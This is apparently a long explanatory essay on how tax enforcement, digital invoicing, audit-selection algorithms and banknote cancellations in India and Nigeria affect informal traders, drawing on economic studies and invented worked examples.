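Some regions had more industries that now faced foreign competition than others did. A draft of *Trade and Informality in the Presence of Labor Market Frictions and Regulations* recounts that Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2019) found that unemployment in the more exposed regions rose relative to the national average over the medium run. In the long run the difference in unemployment vanished, but those regions had more informal employment. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak suggested that informal work had absorbed workers displaced by imports, and that unemployment might have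 been much worse without it.

Ponczek and Ulyssea (2022) tested the idea by comparing regions with weak and strong enforcement of labour law. Where enforcement was weak, foreign competition raised informality more and did not raise unemployment. Registered factories in those regions were also more likely to survive. According to Ulyssea and colleagues, this was most likely because they could cut costs by employing people off the books. Informal work thus protected some formal jobs too, but some workers lost their legal protection.

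Cisneros-Acevedo (2022) found something similar in Peru, where tariff cuts put the least productive informal firms out of business but also led formal firms to hire informal workers. The hiring outweighed the closures, so informality rose overall. McCaig and Pavcnik (2018) showed that trade had the opposite effect in Vietnam, where an agreement with the United States increased exports and drew workers from informal firms into more productive formal ones. Those workers had better jobs to move to, which an enforcement campaign does not by itself provide.

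The timing of enforcement therefore matters. In the two-vendor example, the peanut seller who closes her stall can take a job at 80. In a recession she may find no job, and if the city fines nearly every unlicensed seller, former factory workers can't turn to street selling either.

### Two models of the wider economy

Economists estimate how stricter enforcement would affect wages and employment across a country by using models in which firms and workers react to each other. Two of the most prominent models use data from Brazil and share an author, Costas Meghir, but their predictions for unemployment differ.

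Meghir, Narita and Robin (2015), in *Wages and informality in developing countries*, modelled firms that choose whether to operate formally or informally and workers who look for better jobs both while unemployed and while working. In their model, as in the Brazilian data, some formal and informal firms are equally productive. Tighter enforcement in the model makes it harder for firms to survive on the savings from evasion. Workers move to more productive jobs, and formal firms compete harder for them and pay more. Total output and welfare rise without an increase in unemployment.

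In a 2021 working paper on trade and informality, Dix-Carneiro, Goldberg and colleagues modelled an economy open to imports, in which firms start up, grow, shrink and close. Formal firms in the model bear the costs of labour regulation, such as payroll taxes and the cost of dismissing workers. They conclude that in bad times the informal sector is an "unemployment buffer" but not a "welfare buffer", meaning that informal work keeps people in work after a shock but does not protect the country's overall standard of living.

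| | Meghir and colleagues | Dix-Carneiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Wages and job mobility | Effects of foreign trade |
| Data | Brazilian labour force survey | Several Brazilian sources |
| Unemployment under stricter enforcement | No increase | Increase |
| Productivity or output | Increase | Increase |
| Welfare | Increase | Decrease in the 2021 version, increase in the 2024 version |

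The model in the last row has two versions, which disagree about welfare. In the 2021 version, suppressing informality raised productivity but reduced both employment and welfare. In the 2024 version, as Ulyssea and colleagues describe it, stronger enforcement raises both welfare and unemployment. Because the effect on welfare changes direction, neither version is a very reliable guide to policy. The rise in unemployment seems more reliable, since it appears in both.

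The models probably differ on unemployment because they rest on different assumptions about the jobs that enforcement threatens. If equally productive firms operate in both the formal and informal sectors and formal employers compete for workers, as Meghir and colleagues assume, many informal jobs can become formal or give way to better ones. If hiring is slow and regulation makes each formal job more expensive, some jobs are worth offering only at informal cost, and stricter enforcement eliminates them. Ulyssea estimates that nearly half of Brazil's informal firms could not survive as formal ones, which is some reason to take the second possibility seriously, but the estimate also implies that many could survive.

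Welfare in these models is also a total for the economy, which can rise while some people become poorer. The shirt seller's taxes and a factory worker's higher wage can outweigh the peanut seller's loss even if she receives none of the gains. A government could use those gains to compensate her, but it would have to identify her and choose to pay her.

Both models describe a Brazil where many firms successfully evaded the rules, so their results can't safely be applied to near-certain detection. Simulating that would mean extrapolating far beyond the conditions behind the data. Models have also usually assumed that enforcement costs nothing. That was unrealistic when governments had to pay inspectors to walk the streets. It becomes more realistic as tax offices match digital records by computer, but confiscating carts and hearing appeals still cost money.

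The models are least informative about the period of adjustment. Ulyssea wrote in 2020 that the overall effect on welfare probably depends on this transition, and that the question remained open for future research. Formal firms may eventually hire many of the people who lose informal work, but a vendor without savings needs income in the meantime. Gradual enforcement would give employers time to expand and vendors time to look for other work. A government with a database that identifies every unregistered vendor in one night could enforce the rules without allowing that time, much as India gave its cash traders only a few hours' notice when it cancelled most of its banknotes in 2016.

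## Digital tax records and audit algorithms, 2007 to 2025

A tax office can be almost certain to detect some kinds of unreported income without sending an inspector if it has a second record of the payment from someone other than the taxpayer. Employers file payroll returns that record salaries, for example, but a cash sale of fruit leaves no such record. Over the past two decades, governments have tried to create second records where none existed, and some have used algorithms to choose which taxpayers to audit.

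### Why a second record changes behaviour

As with the two vendors, the expected penalty for a trader who hides income depends on *p*, the chance that the tax office catches her. If she would then owe the unpaid tax plus a fine of the same size, hiding the income costs less on average than declaring it whenever *p* is below one half. Most people in rich countries declare most of their income, even though tax offices audit so few returns that this calculation implies nearly everybody should cheat.

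Henrik Kleven and co-authors studied this puzzle with the Danish tax office in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). They sampled more than 40,000 income tax filers. Inspectors thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year the office sent letters to some people in both groups, warning of either a certain audit or a 50 per cent chance of one.

The Danish audits found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3 per cent of the income reported by employers, banks and other third parties, and on roughly 40 per cent of self-reported income, which no third party reports. Earlier audits and warning letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, because almost all of it was already declared. Danes were mostly unable to cheat on their salaries, because a computer compared every return with the employer's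 figure and the chance of detection was close to 100 per cent. For self-reported income, that chance was little more than the audit rate, and many people did cheat. Overall compliance was high because third parties report most Danish income to the tax office.

### Three firms and a shopper

Value-added tax (VAT) can create a second record of trade between businesses. Each business charges the tax on its sales, deducts the tax it paid on its purchases and sends the difference to the state. In an invented example, the rate is 10 per cent and a shop sells shirts to the public.

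| Business | Sales | Purchases | VAT charged | VAT deducted | VAT sent to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shirtmaker | 200 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Shop | 300 | 200 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

If the weaver leaves her sale off her return, the state can detect it from the shirtmaker's claim to deduct 10. She would like to write a smaller invoice, but the shirtmaker wants a full one because his deduction depends on it. A shopper has nothing to deduct and usually throws the receipt away. If the shop sells a third of its shirts for cash and leaves those sales off its return, it reports sales of 200, charges 20 in tax, deducts 20 and sends the state nothing.

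The state still collects 20 from the two suppliers. It would collect the same 20 if the shop were an unregistered stall, because an unregistered trader cannot deduct the VAT she paid on her stock. Informal sellers who buy from registered suppliers therefore already bear some of the tax.

A shop that hides many sales may also buy some stock without invoices so that its purchases do not look too large for its declared sales. The missing records then spread up the supply chain. Dina Pomeranz tested this logic in two experiments in Chile (*No Taxation without Information*, 2015). In the first, which covered more than 400,000 firms, the tax office sent about 100,000 of them a letter warning of closer monitoring. Firms responded mainly by declaring more sales to final consumers. Their declared sales to other businesses changed little, presumably because invoices had already kept those figures fairly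 accurate.

In the second experiment, the office told half of about 5,600 small firms it suspected of evasion to expect an audit. The suppliers of the warned firms then paid more VAT, but the firms' business customers did not. A firm that expects an audit wants an invoice for everything it buys, and its suppliers have to declare the sales on those invoices.

### Paying shoppers to ask for receipts

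In 2007, the Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to close the gap at the final sale by starting a programme that rewarded shoppers for getting receipts. A shopper could give the cashier a taxpayer number, and the shop had to report the receipt to the state under that number. The shopper received part of the tax back and earned lottery tickets. Shoppers could also check online whether the shop had reported the purchase, and complain if it had not.

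*Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019), by Joana Naritomi, compared retailers with wholesalers, whose customers are mostly businesses. Retailers' reported revenue rose by at least 21 per cent over four years. Tax revenue net of the rewards rose by only 9.3 per cent, partly because retailers also reported higher expenses. The programme also reduced privacy by attaching people's names to purchases they could otherwise have made anonymously.

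When Ecuador's tax office uncovered undeclared revenue, firms offset almost all of it by reporting higher costs. The office notified firms whose declared revenue was lower than third-party information implied. Paul Carrillo, Pomeranz and Monica Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) that firms that amended their returns reported more revenue, and matched the office's estimate if it had given them one. But they also reported 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue. Corporate income tax falls on profit, so each extra dollar of revenue added only four cents to taxable profit.

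Reported costs are harder to check than sales, particularly when the supposed supplier is informal, so a company can overstate its costs to offset recorded sales. Many small traders can't do this because they pay tax on turnover and can't deduct costs. A record of their digital takings may raise their tax bills more reliably than a similar record raises a company's.

### Electronic invoices and cash registers

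In the 1990s the International Monetary Fund recommended a one-page VAT return showing only a firm's total sales and purchases, and almost every country adopted it. *When Enforcement Goes Digital* (Mazhar Waseem, 2025) describes how governments have since begun requiring more detail. More than 40 countries now require some firms to report individual transactions. Under e-invoicing, a firm sends each invoice through a government platform, often as it makes the sale. Under e-reporting, it submits a list of its transactions with its regular return. Electronic fiscal devices are cash registers that record retail sales and transmit them to the tax office.

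| Country | Measure | Result in the studies that Waseem reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | E-invoicing | Reported sales, purchases and value added rose by more than 5% in the first year |
| Pakistan | E-reporting | Firms' VAT payments rose by nearly 30% |
| Ethiopia | Electronic sales machines | VAT revenue rose by 48% |
| Rwanda | E-invoicing | Modest effect alone, but about $32,000 more VAT per firm when combined with audits |
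| Rwanda | Electronic cash registers | VAT revenue rose by 5.4%, far less than expected |
| Kenya | Electronic cash registers | No sustained increase in VAT revenue |

Kenya was the first country in East Africa to introduce electronic tax registers, in 2005, but many businesses avoided using them. Across the region, officials rarely compared data from the machines with tax returns and did little to make sellers issue receipts. Some sellers who do use the machines install software called a "zapper", which deletes sales records before they reach the tax office.

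In a field experiment in Tanzania, which Waseem also reviews, Bachas and Manang (2025) tested the effect of adding the missing enforcement. Surprise inspections and taxpayer education raised recorded daily sales by about 2 per cent and the number of receipts by 4 per cent, with larger firms accounting for most of the increase. An information campaign without inspections had no effect, much as information alone had not persuaded firms in Belo Horizonte to register.

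Automatic matching catches a seller who hides a sale that the buyer has declared, but it misses two firms that agree on the same false invoice, or a supplier that collects VAT from its customers and disappears. It also produced far too many alarms in Uganda, where the amounts that sellers and buyers reported for their monthly trade with each other differed in 79 per cent of cases (Almunia and co-authors, 2024). Waseem attributes many such mismatches to reporting errors rather than deliberate evasion. A tax office that pursued all of them would spend much of its time on false positives.

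Several governments have extended these systems to smaller businesses. India began e-invoicing in 2020 with firms whose annual turnover exceeded 5 billion rupees, and had lowered the threshold to 50 million by August 2023. Since January 2024, Italy has required even registered businesses with a turnover of €25,000 to use e-invoicing. Vietnam brought many household traders into its e-invoice system in 2025.

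### What compliance costs a small firm

The best evidence on the burden comes from Pakistan, where Waseem and three co-authors surveyed firms about the cost of preparing and filing VAT returns. The smallest firms spent more on this than they paid in VAT, while the largest spent less than 20 per cent of what they paid. More than three-quarters of the cost came from listing individual transactions, which suggests that the old one-page return would have been cheap even for a small shop.

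Keeping such a list requires a computer, software and someone who can use both, which together cost nearly as much for fifty sales as for five hundred. These expenses add to the cost of registering, and that cost is why the peanut seller closes her stall when enforcement is strict.

Waseem weighs these costs against the extra revenue with a formula from Keen and Slemrod (2017):

change in welfare = (φ − 1) × extra revenue − φ × extra administrative cost − extra compliance cost

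Here φ is the value to society of one unit of public money. The formula subtracts 1 from it because each unit of tax the state gains is a unit some taxpayer loses. Waseem sets φ at 1.5, assumes that a reporting system raises VAT revenue by 24 per cent, and puts administrative costs at 1 per cent of the extra revenue. The extra revenue then produces a gain of 12 per cent of VAT, which administrative costs reduce by 0.36 percentage points. The table below attributes three-quarters of a firm's compliance cost to the reporting system, in line with the Pakistani survey. All amounts are percentages of the VAT the firm pays.

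| Total compliance cost | Part due to reporting | Net welfare effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (a large firm) | 11.25 | +0.4 |
| 40 | 30 | −18.4 |
| 100 (among the smallest) | 75 | −63.4 |

In a December 2025 policy brief, Waseem concludes that the effect is positive for the largest fifth of firms, marginal for the next fifth and negative for the smallest. The result for large firms turns negative if their compliance cost is 16 per cent instead of 15. It also depends on φ, the value of public money, which comes from a study of spending on school buildings in California. If φ were 2 in a country with few schools and clinics, large firms would produce a clear gain, but the smallest would still produce a heavy loss.

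The sensible response is to exempt small firms, as Waseem recommends. The largest 20 per cent of firms typically pay more than 80 per cent of VAT, so a government would lose little revenue. India and Italy have instead been lowering their thresholds, though neither has reached businesses as small as a fruit cart.

### Inspectors and an algorithm in Senegal

More records help a tax office only if it can tell which ones deserve attention. Until 2017, tax inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms to audit, using a few rules of thumb rather than a formula. For example, they avoided firms with low turnover and firms that colleagues had recently audited. Such discretion lets inspectors use what they know, but it also lets them spare friends or pursue enemies. In *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) registered a trial with the tax office and asked whether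 low-income countries should leave the choice to inspectors or give it to a risk-scoring algorithm.

The trial covered the audit programmes of 2018 to 2020. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, an early draft by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), gives the fullest account of the design. Inspectors chose half of the full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and the algorithm chose the other half. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, inspectors and the algorithm chose equal shares and the researchers picked the rest at random.

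The algorithm was a scoring formula that an inspector could follow on paper. The researchers first merged each firm's tax returns with customs records, government payments to suppliers and, in later years, lists of transactions between firms. They then looked for two kinds of warning sign:

- A discrepancy is a conflict between a firm's own return and somebody else's record. A firm that declares sales of 50 million CFA francs after importing goods worth 80 million has one.
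- An anomaly is a difference from similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin.

The last version of the formula used four discrepancies and six anomalies, and gave each one points according to its size. The researchers set the weights by judgment and gave more to discrepancies, because an anomaly such as a low profit margin may only mean a bad year. They added up the points over four years of returns, counted recent years slightly more, and put the firms with the highest totals on the audit list.

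The reported results changed a great deal as the researchers gathered and digitised more of the audit records.

| Version | Whether inspectors carried out the algorithm's audits | Evasion detected in the algorithm's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, January 2022 | 4 percentage points less likely to start them | Statistically equivalent amounts |
| Seminar abstract, 2024 | Less likely | Similar amount |
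| Discussion paper, 2025 | 18 points less likely | 89% less |
| World Bank record, 2026 | 17 points less likely | 47% less |

The first draft's findings were preliminary because its data on outcomes were incomplete. In the 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer still reported similar amounts of evasion, and also that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less staff. The figure of 89 per cent appears in Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, and in an earlier abstract of the World Bank's edition of the paper. The latest figure, 47 per cent, appears in the World Bank's current abstract, in a catalogue entry updated in May 2026, and in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026), which holds the study's code.

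Neither abstract explains the change, but the two figures may describe the same gap. If inspectors' cases uncovered 189 francs for every 100 uncovered by the algorithm's, the inspectors found 89 per cent more and the algorithm found 47 per cent less. The earlier abstracts may have attached the percentage to the wrong group. The other result also changed, from 18 points to 17, so the researchers may instead have revised the analysis. Two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), ran the final code on the original data and reproduced every table and figure in the main paper, which makes a calculation error unlikely.

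On the latest figures, the algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective, even though they needed less staff, and they did not reduce corruption. The lack of effect on corruption removes one of the main arguments for taking the choice of audits away from inspectors, at least in this trial.

### Why the algorithm did worse

Bachas and colleagues think that inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data could explain their results. According to the 2022 draft, only about 28 per cent of taxpayers appeared in any third-party record. For the others, the formula could compare a firm's return only with its earlier returns and those of similar firms, which may all have been false. Bachas and colleagues found that, in full audits, the algorithm's cases were about 11 percentage points less likely than the inspectors' to end in a demand for payment when there were no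 third-party data on the firm, and about 10 points more likely when there were. These estimates are preliminary, but they fit the Danish and Chilean findings on the importance of a second record.

In the 2019 programme, the algorithm also picked smaller firms, with an average declared turnover of 290 million CFA francs a year, against 463 million for the firms inspectors picked. It treated a low declaration as a sign of risk, which is reasonable, but a small firm that hides half its sales can owe less in unpaid tax than a large one that hides a tenth.

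The inspectors knew which cases the algorithm had chosen, because the spreadsheets marked those as "New methods". They started 57 per cent of the full audits they had chosen themselves and 44 per cent of the algorithm's. In the 2019 programme they spent an average of 41 days on each of their own cases and 19 on each of the algorithm's. They may have recognised the algorithm's weak cases early and dropped them, or found less in its cases because they looked less hard. The trial could not separate the two explanations, since it changed only who chose the cases and not the inspectors' pay or careers. The director-general urged staff to work through both lists in a set order, but in the draft's tallies about two-thirds of the audits inspectors started were on neither list.

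The researchers also tested whether a better algorithm would have helped, using a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They estimated that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. This estimate is more informative about modern methods than the scoring formula is, but it has the same limits. The tax office had few digital records of past audits for a model to learn from, and it had found evasion only where inspectors had chosen to look.

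The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that a better formula cannot make up for missing records. It is weak evidence about current AI, because the score used ten indicators and did not learn from results, while a language model can also read contracts, scanned invoices and company websites. A tax office that uses one, as some did by 2026, may gain data as well as better predictions, though neither helps with a trader who has left no records.

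### Where algorithms have done better

Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues trained a model on the tax returns of every sole trader in Italy and the records of many past audits. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, they estimated that replacing the least promising 10 per cent of audits with ones the model selected would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 per cent. The estimate is based on past audits rather than a trial, so it does not show whether inspectors would work as hard on cases a computer selected as on their own.

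In some years, Pakistan's tax office picked firms to audit completely at random, so data from those years avoid the problem of learning from inspectors' choices. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, trained models on these data to predict how much money an audit recovers at once, how it affects the taxpayer's later payments and how much it costs the office. An algorithm that accounts for audit costs might leave more small traders alone than one that ranks them by how suspicious they look.

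Research on a different tax in Senegal found the opposite. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) compared officials' judgments with algorithms during the country's first digital property tax census, which a World Bank blog post describes. They found that the algorithms were more accurate and treated owners more fairly, and that fully rule-based systems did better than those that combined rules with officials' discretion. The officials did worse because they knew too little, not because they colluded with owners. Houses are visible to census workers, whereas a firm's hidden sales may be known only to the owner and perhaps to an experienced inspector.

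Officials' knowledge also mattered in Peru, where the environmental enforcement agency tried letting a computer assign cases to its analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that this cut the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving the complicated cases to experienced staff. Suggesting a completion date for each case raised the share by about 4 points.

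Tax offices can also collect the missing records directly. *Fraud Detection Under Limited State Capacity* (Stein, 2025), another experiment in Senegal, found that asking large firms about their suppliers was a cost-efficient way to detect evasion. Such requests miss small businesses that sell only to the public.

None of this research covers many of the poorest traders. In 2019 the Senegalese trial's data included returns from only 62 firms under the simplified tax for small businesses. But the algorithm did select firms with lower declarations than the inspectors had. Firms that declared less than 16 million CFA francs a year (about €25,000) had virtually no chance of an audit when inspectors chose. Firms with extremely low declarations had an almost 10 per cent chance of appearing on the algorithm's list. The inspectors had probably ignored such firms to save time rather than out of sympathy,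 and a tax office that automates more of its work has less reason to ignore them.

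## Taking cash away: India, Nigeria and later experiments

A trader who takes only cash leaves almost no records for an audit algorithm to score. A government that wants records of her sales can encourage her customers to pay by phone or card, or it can make cash so scarce that they have little choice. India cancelled most of its banknotes by value in 2016, and Nigeria did the same in 2022 and 2023, although street traders were not the main target in either country.

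Taking cash out of circulation can hurt an informal trader in two ways. Customers with no other way to pay stop buying from her. Those with a bank account or mobile wallet pay electronically, which lets a bank, and perhaps the tax office, see more of her takings. AI monitoring directly affects only the second harm, because software can examine payment records but does not cause a shortage of banknotes.

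Both can happen at once, as in this invented example. A fruit vendor sells 100 a day, 60 of it in cash. When cash runs out, half of her cash sales move to her QR code and she loses the other half. When cash returns, her lost customers come back, but half of the sales that moved to the QR code stay there. The tax office receives her QR payment records and charges 5 per cent on those sales.

| | Cash sales | Recorded sales | Total sales | Tax |
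|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 60 | 40 | 100 | 2.00 |
| During the shortage | 0 | 70 | 70 | 3.50 |
| After the shortage | 45 | 55 | 100 | 2.75 |

During the shortage she loses 30 a day in sales and pays 1.50 a day more in tax. Afterwards her sales recover, but she pays 0.75 a day more in tax than before the shortage for as long as those customers keep paying by phone. If the tax office never received the records, she would pay no tax but would still lose just as many sales during the shortage.

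### India's missing banknotes

At 8.15 pm on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, worth about $7.50 and $15, would cease to be legal tender at midnight. They made up 86 per cent of the currency in circulation. People could deposit the notes at a bank until the end of December but could spend them only on a few things, such as utility bills and train tickets. The government said the policy, which it called demonetisation, was meant to attack "black money" (wealth accumulated illegally in cash), reduce corruption and remove counterfeit notes. In the following months, according to *Does going cashless make you tax-rich?* (2022) by Das, Gadenne and colleagues, officials also argued that electronic payments would leave records that tax offices could use.

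To keep the plan secret, the government had printed few of the new 500- and 2,000-rupee notes in advance, and the presses could not catch up quickly. *Cash and the Economy*, by Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of what followed. They calculate that usable currency fell by 75 per cent overnight. The central bank at first limited account withdrawals to 20,000 rupees (about $300) a week, and it issued 21 notices of rule changes in November alone. The typical district had 42 per cent of its earlier cash supply in December and 83 per cent by March 2017, and its shortage was over by June.

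Some districts received new notes much sooner than others, and Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared them to measure the damage. Simply comparing India before and after November 2016 would have mixed the effects of the shortage with those of other events, such as a rise in the oil price and a better monsoon. Those events affected the whole country, so they cannot easily explain why a district with few new notes did worse than one with many.

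The comparison is fair only if the central bank did not send notes to places that were going to do well anyway. Very few officials knew of the plan in advance, and the bank did not know where the old notes were, so it probably could not have matched supply to local conditions in the first weeks. It did not start adjusting the allocation until early 2017. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues checked that jobs and night-time lighting had followed similar paths in both kinds of district before the announcement.

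For each district they calculated *Z*, its supply of cash in December 2016 as a share of its supply before the announcement. Their main estimate for employment amounts to this relationship:

change in ln(employment rate) = *a* + 0.034 × ln(*Z*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is the change common to all districts. A district near the bottom of the range had 22 per cent of its earlier cash, and one near the top had 70 per cent. The logarithm of 0.70/0.22 is about 1.16, and multiplying this by 0.034 gives 0.039. Employment therefore fell by about 4 per cent more in the poorly supplied district.

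Both main measures, employment and light at night, cover informal work. The employment figures came from a private household survey of about 110,000 adults a month, which counted people who ran a business or helped in a family one. Satellites recorded the light, which dims when shops close early or factories cancel a shift.

| Measure | Gap between poorly and well supplied districts | Implied fall for India as a whole |
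|---|---|---|
| Employment | 4.0% | 3.3 percentage points |
| Output, estimated from night lights | 4.2% | 3.6 percentage points |
| Bank credit | 2.3% | At least 2 percentage points |

The employment estimate becomes smaller and statistically insignificant when every district counts equally, regardless of how many people were surveyed there. But satellite data and household interviews are very different sources, so their close agreement is reassuring. Both gaps lasted into the spring of 2017 and then disappeared as cash returned.

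The national figures add up the estimated losses of all districts, and Chodorow-Reich and colleagues argue that the true losses were larger. If shoppers in a district without cash stop buying shirts, a weaver in a district with enough cash loses work. Her loss narrows the gap between the two districts, so comparing them does not capture it. They conclude that the shortage reduced economic activity by at least 3 percentage points in November and December, and lowered growth for the quarter by at least 2 percentage points. The estimate also omits any effect that was the same everywhere, such as a loss of confidence in the government.

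India's official growth figures showed no such fall. Statisticians survey informal businesses only every few years, and between surveys they estimate informal output mainly from what formal firms produce. If a stallholder lost half her customers in December 2016, the loss did not affect that quarter's figures. If those customers went to a supermarket with a card reader instead, measured output could have risen. The government's chief economist acknowledged that the official data would understate the harm.

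Output still fell far less than the supply of cash. Between October and December, card payments at shops rose about sixfold nationally and e-wallet payments doubled. Some shopkeepers also sold on credit or kept accepting the old notes. Customers therefore got around much of the shortage, often by paying in ways that left a record.

### Casual workers and people without bank accounts

Many formal companies in India rely on informal workers and small suppliers, whom they pay in cash. *The Supply-Side Effects of India's Demonetization* (Subramaniam, 2019) found that companies in industries that used more cash cut back more on labour and materials after demonetization. Where an industry's cash use was one standard deviation higher, labour fell by a further 1.5 percentage points as a share of value added, and materials by a further 1.6 points.

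Casual labourers, among whom Subramaniam counted hawkers and support staff, became more likely than formal workers to report being unemployed. The effects on companies were smaller by the following quarter, but the company data left out informal firms, which probably suffered more. Wholesalers and retailers in a survey by Banerjee and Kala, which Subramaniam cites, reported 40 per cent lower sales in December and January, though traders asked about a crisis may misremember ordinary months.

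The value of agricultural trade fell by more than 16 per cent in the short run, mostly because prices dropped, according to an estimate by Aggarwal and Narayanan reviewed in *Taxing the untaxed?* (Wu and Ko, 2025). Another study in the review estimated that rural households lost about $20 on average over two months and found sharper declines in households headed by women.

People with a bank account could dispose of the old notes much more easily. Those without one could exchange a small amount at a counter each day, but many overwhelmed branches discouraged non-customers. In *Do households care about cash?*, Karmakar and Narayanan (2019) followed about 100,000 households, 17 per cent of which had no bank account. They compared the income and spending of households with and without an account, dividing each group into quarters by the value of their possessions.

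In December 2016, households without bank accounts in the poorest quarter saw their income fall by more than 2 per cent and their spending by about 3 per cent, relative to similar households with accounts. In the richest quarter, the falls were more than 5 per cent and about 7 per cent. That quarter included many business owners, whose incomes fell most of all. Households with accounts lost cash too, so these figures measure only the extra loss from having no account, not the full loss from the shortage.

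Income and spending began to recover in January. More households also reported debts, including to moneylenders and local shops, and they had borrowed mainly to pay for everyday consumption. The survey recorded whether a household had borrowed but not how much, so Karmakar and Narayanan could not tell how large the debts were. A family that borrowed from a moneylender in December might still have been repaying the loan long after its income recovered.

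None of these losses required the state to learn anything about the people who suffered them. A hawker whose customers had no cash would have lost sales even if India had no tax office.

### Whether demonetisation formalised anything

Depositing old notes made people more visible to the tax department. In January 2017 it began Operation Clean Money, which compared people's large deposits with the income they had declared. Those who could not explain their money faced tax of up to 75 per cent. But holders returned about 99 per cent of the cancelled notes, so few hoards became worthless, and wealth in land, gold or foreign accounts was never at risk.

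Das and colleagues studied the short-run effect on taxpayers in West Bengal, using the quarterly VAT returns of 113,349 firms from January 2016 to March 2017. New notes reached the public through bank branches known as currency chests. Where these branches held a small share of local deposits, new notes arrived more slowly and customers turned more to electronic payment. Das and colleagues used this difference to estimate how electronic payments affected firms' reported sales.

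The method also controls for changes in local activity, using night lights and household income, to try to separate the effect of visibility from the harm caused by the cash shortage. It estimates that a 1 per cent rise in electronic payments increases reported sales by about 0.028 per cent. Electronic payments through card terminals grew about sixfold, which implies that firms reported about 5 per cent more sales (6^0.028 ≈ 1.05). That is roughly half of the increase that West Bengal's firms reported in the period.

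Before November 2016, card payments equalled only about 0.3 per cent of reported sales, and even after growing sixfold they were too small to explain the increase in reported sales on their own. Owners may have feared that a tax official who saw a few electronic sales would suspect many unrecorded ones. The increase came mostly from smaller firms. It is uncertain whether firms paid more tax as a result, because the estimates for tax paid were positive but imprecise. Firms also became slightly more likely to claim deductions for purchases, a milder version of what companies in Ecuador did when the tax office found their hidden revenue.

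The two harms partly overlap even in this study. Some of the increase in reported sales may have come from shoppers who left unregistered stalls for registered shops with card readers. The shops would have reported more sales without becoming more honest, and the stallholders would have lost customers because of the cash shortage. The data cover only firms that had registered by April 2016, so Das and colleagues could not measure how much of this happened or test whether informal businesses registered.

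Wu and Ko took a longer view, using national data from 2005 to 2022. No second India without demonetisation exists, so they built a substitute from 14 other Asia-Pacific economies. This technique, the synthetic control method, gives each country a weight so that the weighted average resembles India before 2016. The estimated effect in a later year is the gap between India and that average:

effect = India's tax revenue − Σ (weight of country *j* × tax revenue of country *j*)

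The weights add up to 1, and revenue is measured as a percentage of GDP. By 2022 India collected 1.94 percentage points of GDP more in taxes on sales and production than its substitute. Wu and Ko then repeated the exercise for each of the other countries as if it had cancelled its banknotes too. India's gap was the most unusual after they adjusted for how closely each substitute had matched its country before 2016. But with only 15 countries, India would come first by chance about one time in 15.

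Income and profits taxes did not rise significantly. Wu and Ko argue that both kinds of tax should have risen if demonetisation had brought informal businesses into the tax system. They attribute most of the rise in sales taxes to the Goods and Services Tax, which replaced a mixture of state and national taxes in July 2017. A business can deduct the tax on its purchases under this system only if its suppliers have registered and complied, so it has a reason to avoid informal suppliers.

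Their explanation is plausible, but the income-tax result is weaker evidence than it looks. Many informal traders earn too little to owe income tax, so registering them might have raised hardly any. Wu and Ko also found no lasting change in the size of the informal economy, though their estimates come from an economic model and end in 2020. Their findings are compatible with those of Das and colleagues, because registered firms in one state may have declared more of their sales for a few months while the country's informal businesses remained informal.

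Cash in circulation recovered relative to India's GDP after demonetisation. Notes and coins had been worth 11 to 12 per cent of GDP beforehand. The ratio fell to about 9 per cent in 2016 and partly recovered in 2017. From 2018 to 2022, it stayed close to the ratio for the substitute India used for comparison, except for a temporary increase in 2020.

It is harder to tell whether electronic payments stayed high. Wu and Ko found that they surged in 2016 and 2017 and then returned to their earlier pattern. But one of their two measures is a growth rate, which can return to normal while the total remains high. Both measures also cover only cards and prepaid electronic money, so they leave out direct transfers between bank accounts, which is how most Indian QR code payments are made. Das and colleagues found that in mid-2019, card payments at shops in West Bengal were still well above their old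 level. A country can therefore have as much cash relative to its economy as before and still have far more records of what people buy.

### Nigeria's redesigned notes

In October 2022 the Central Bank of Nigeria announced that it would replace the 200-, 500- and 1,000-naira notes. It blamed hoarding, counterfeiting and ransom payments to kidnappers, and wanted Nigerians to use less cash. People had until 31 January 2023 to hand in their old notes, and the bank later extended the deadline to 10 February. Nigerians had about three months' notice, compared with less than four hours in India, but cash still ran short because banks took in old notes much faster than the central bank supplied new ones. Currency in circulation fell from about 3.3 trillion naira in October to just under 1 trillion in February.

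The shortage was worse for market traders than in the fruit vendor's example, because electronic payments often failed too. The sudden demand strained banks' systems, so a seller might hand over her goods and wait hours for the money to arrive. Agents who paid out cash from card terminals charged steep premiums, and traders selling perishable goods such as tomatoes could not wait for either problem to pass.

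Nigeria's statistics office reported that annual economic growth slowed from 3.5 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 to 2.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2023, and attributed the slowdown to the lack of cash. Agriculture shrank by 0.9 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of Indian districts, because a fuel shortage and a presidential election also disrupted trade in those months.

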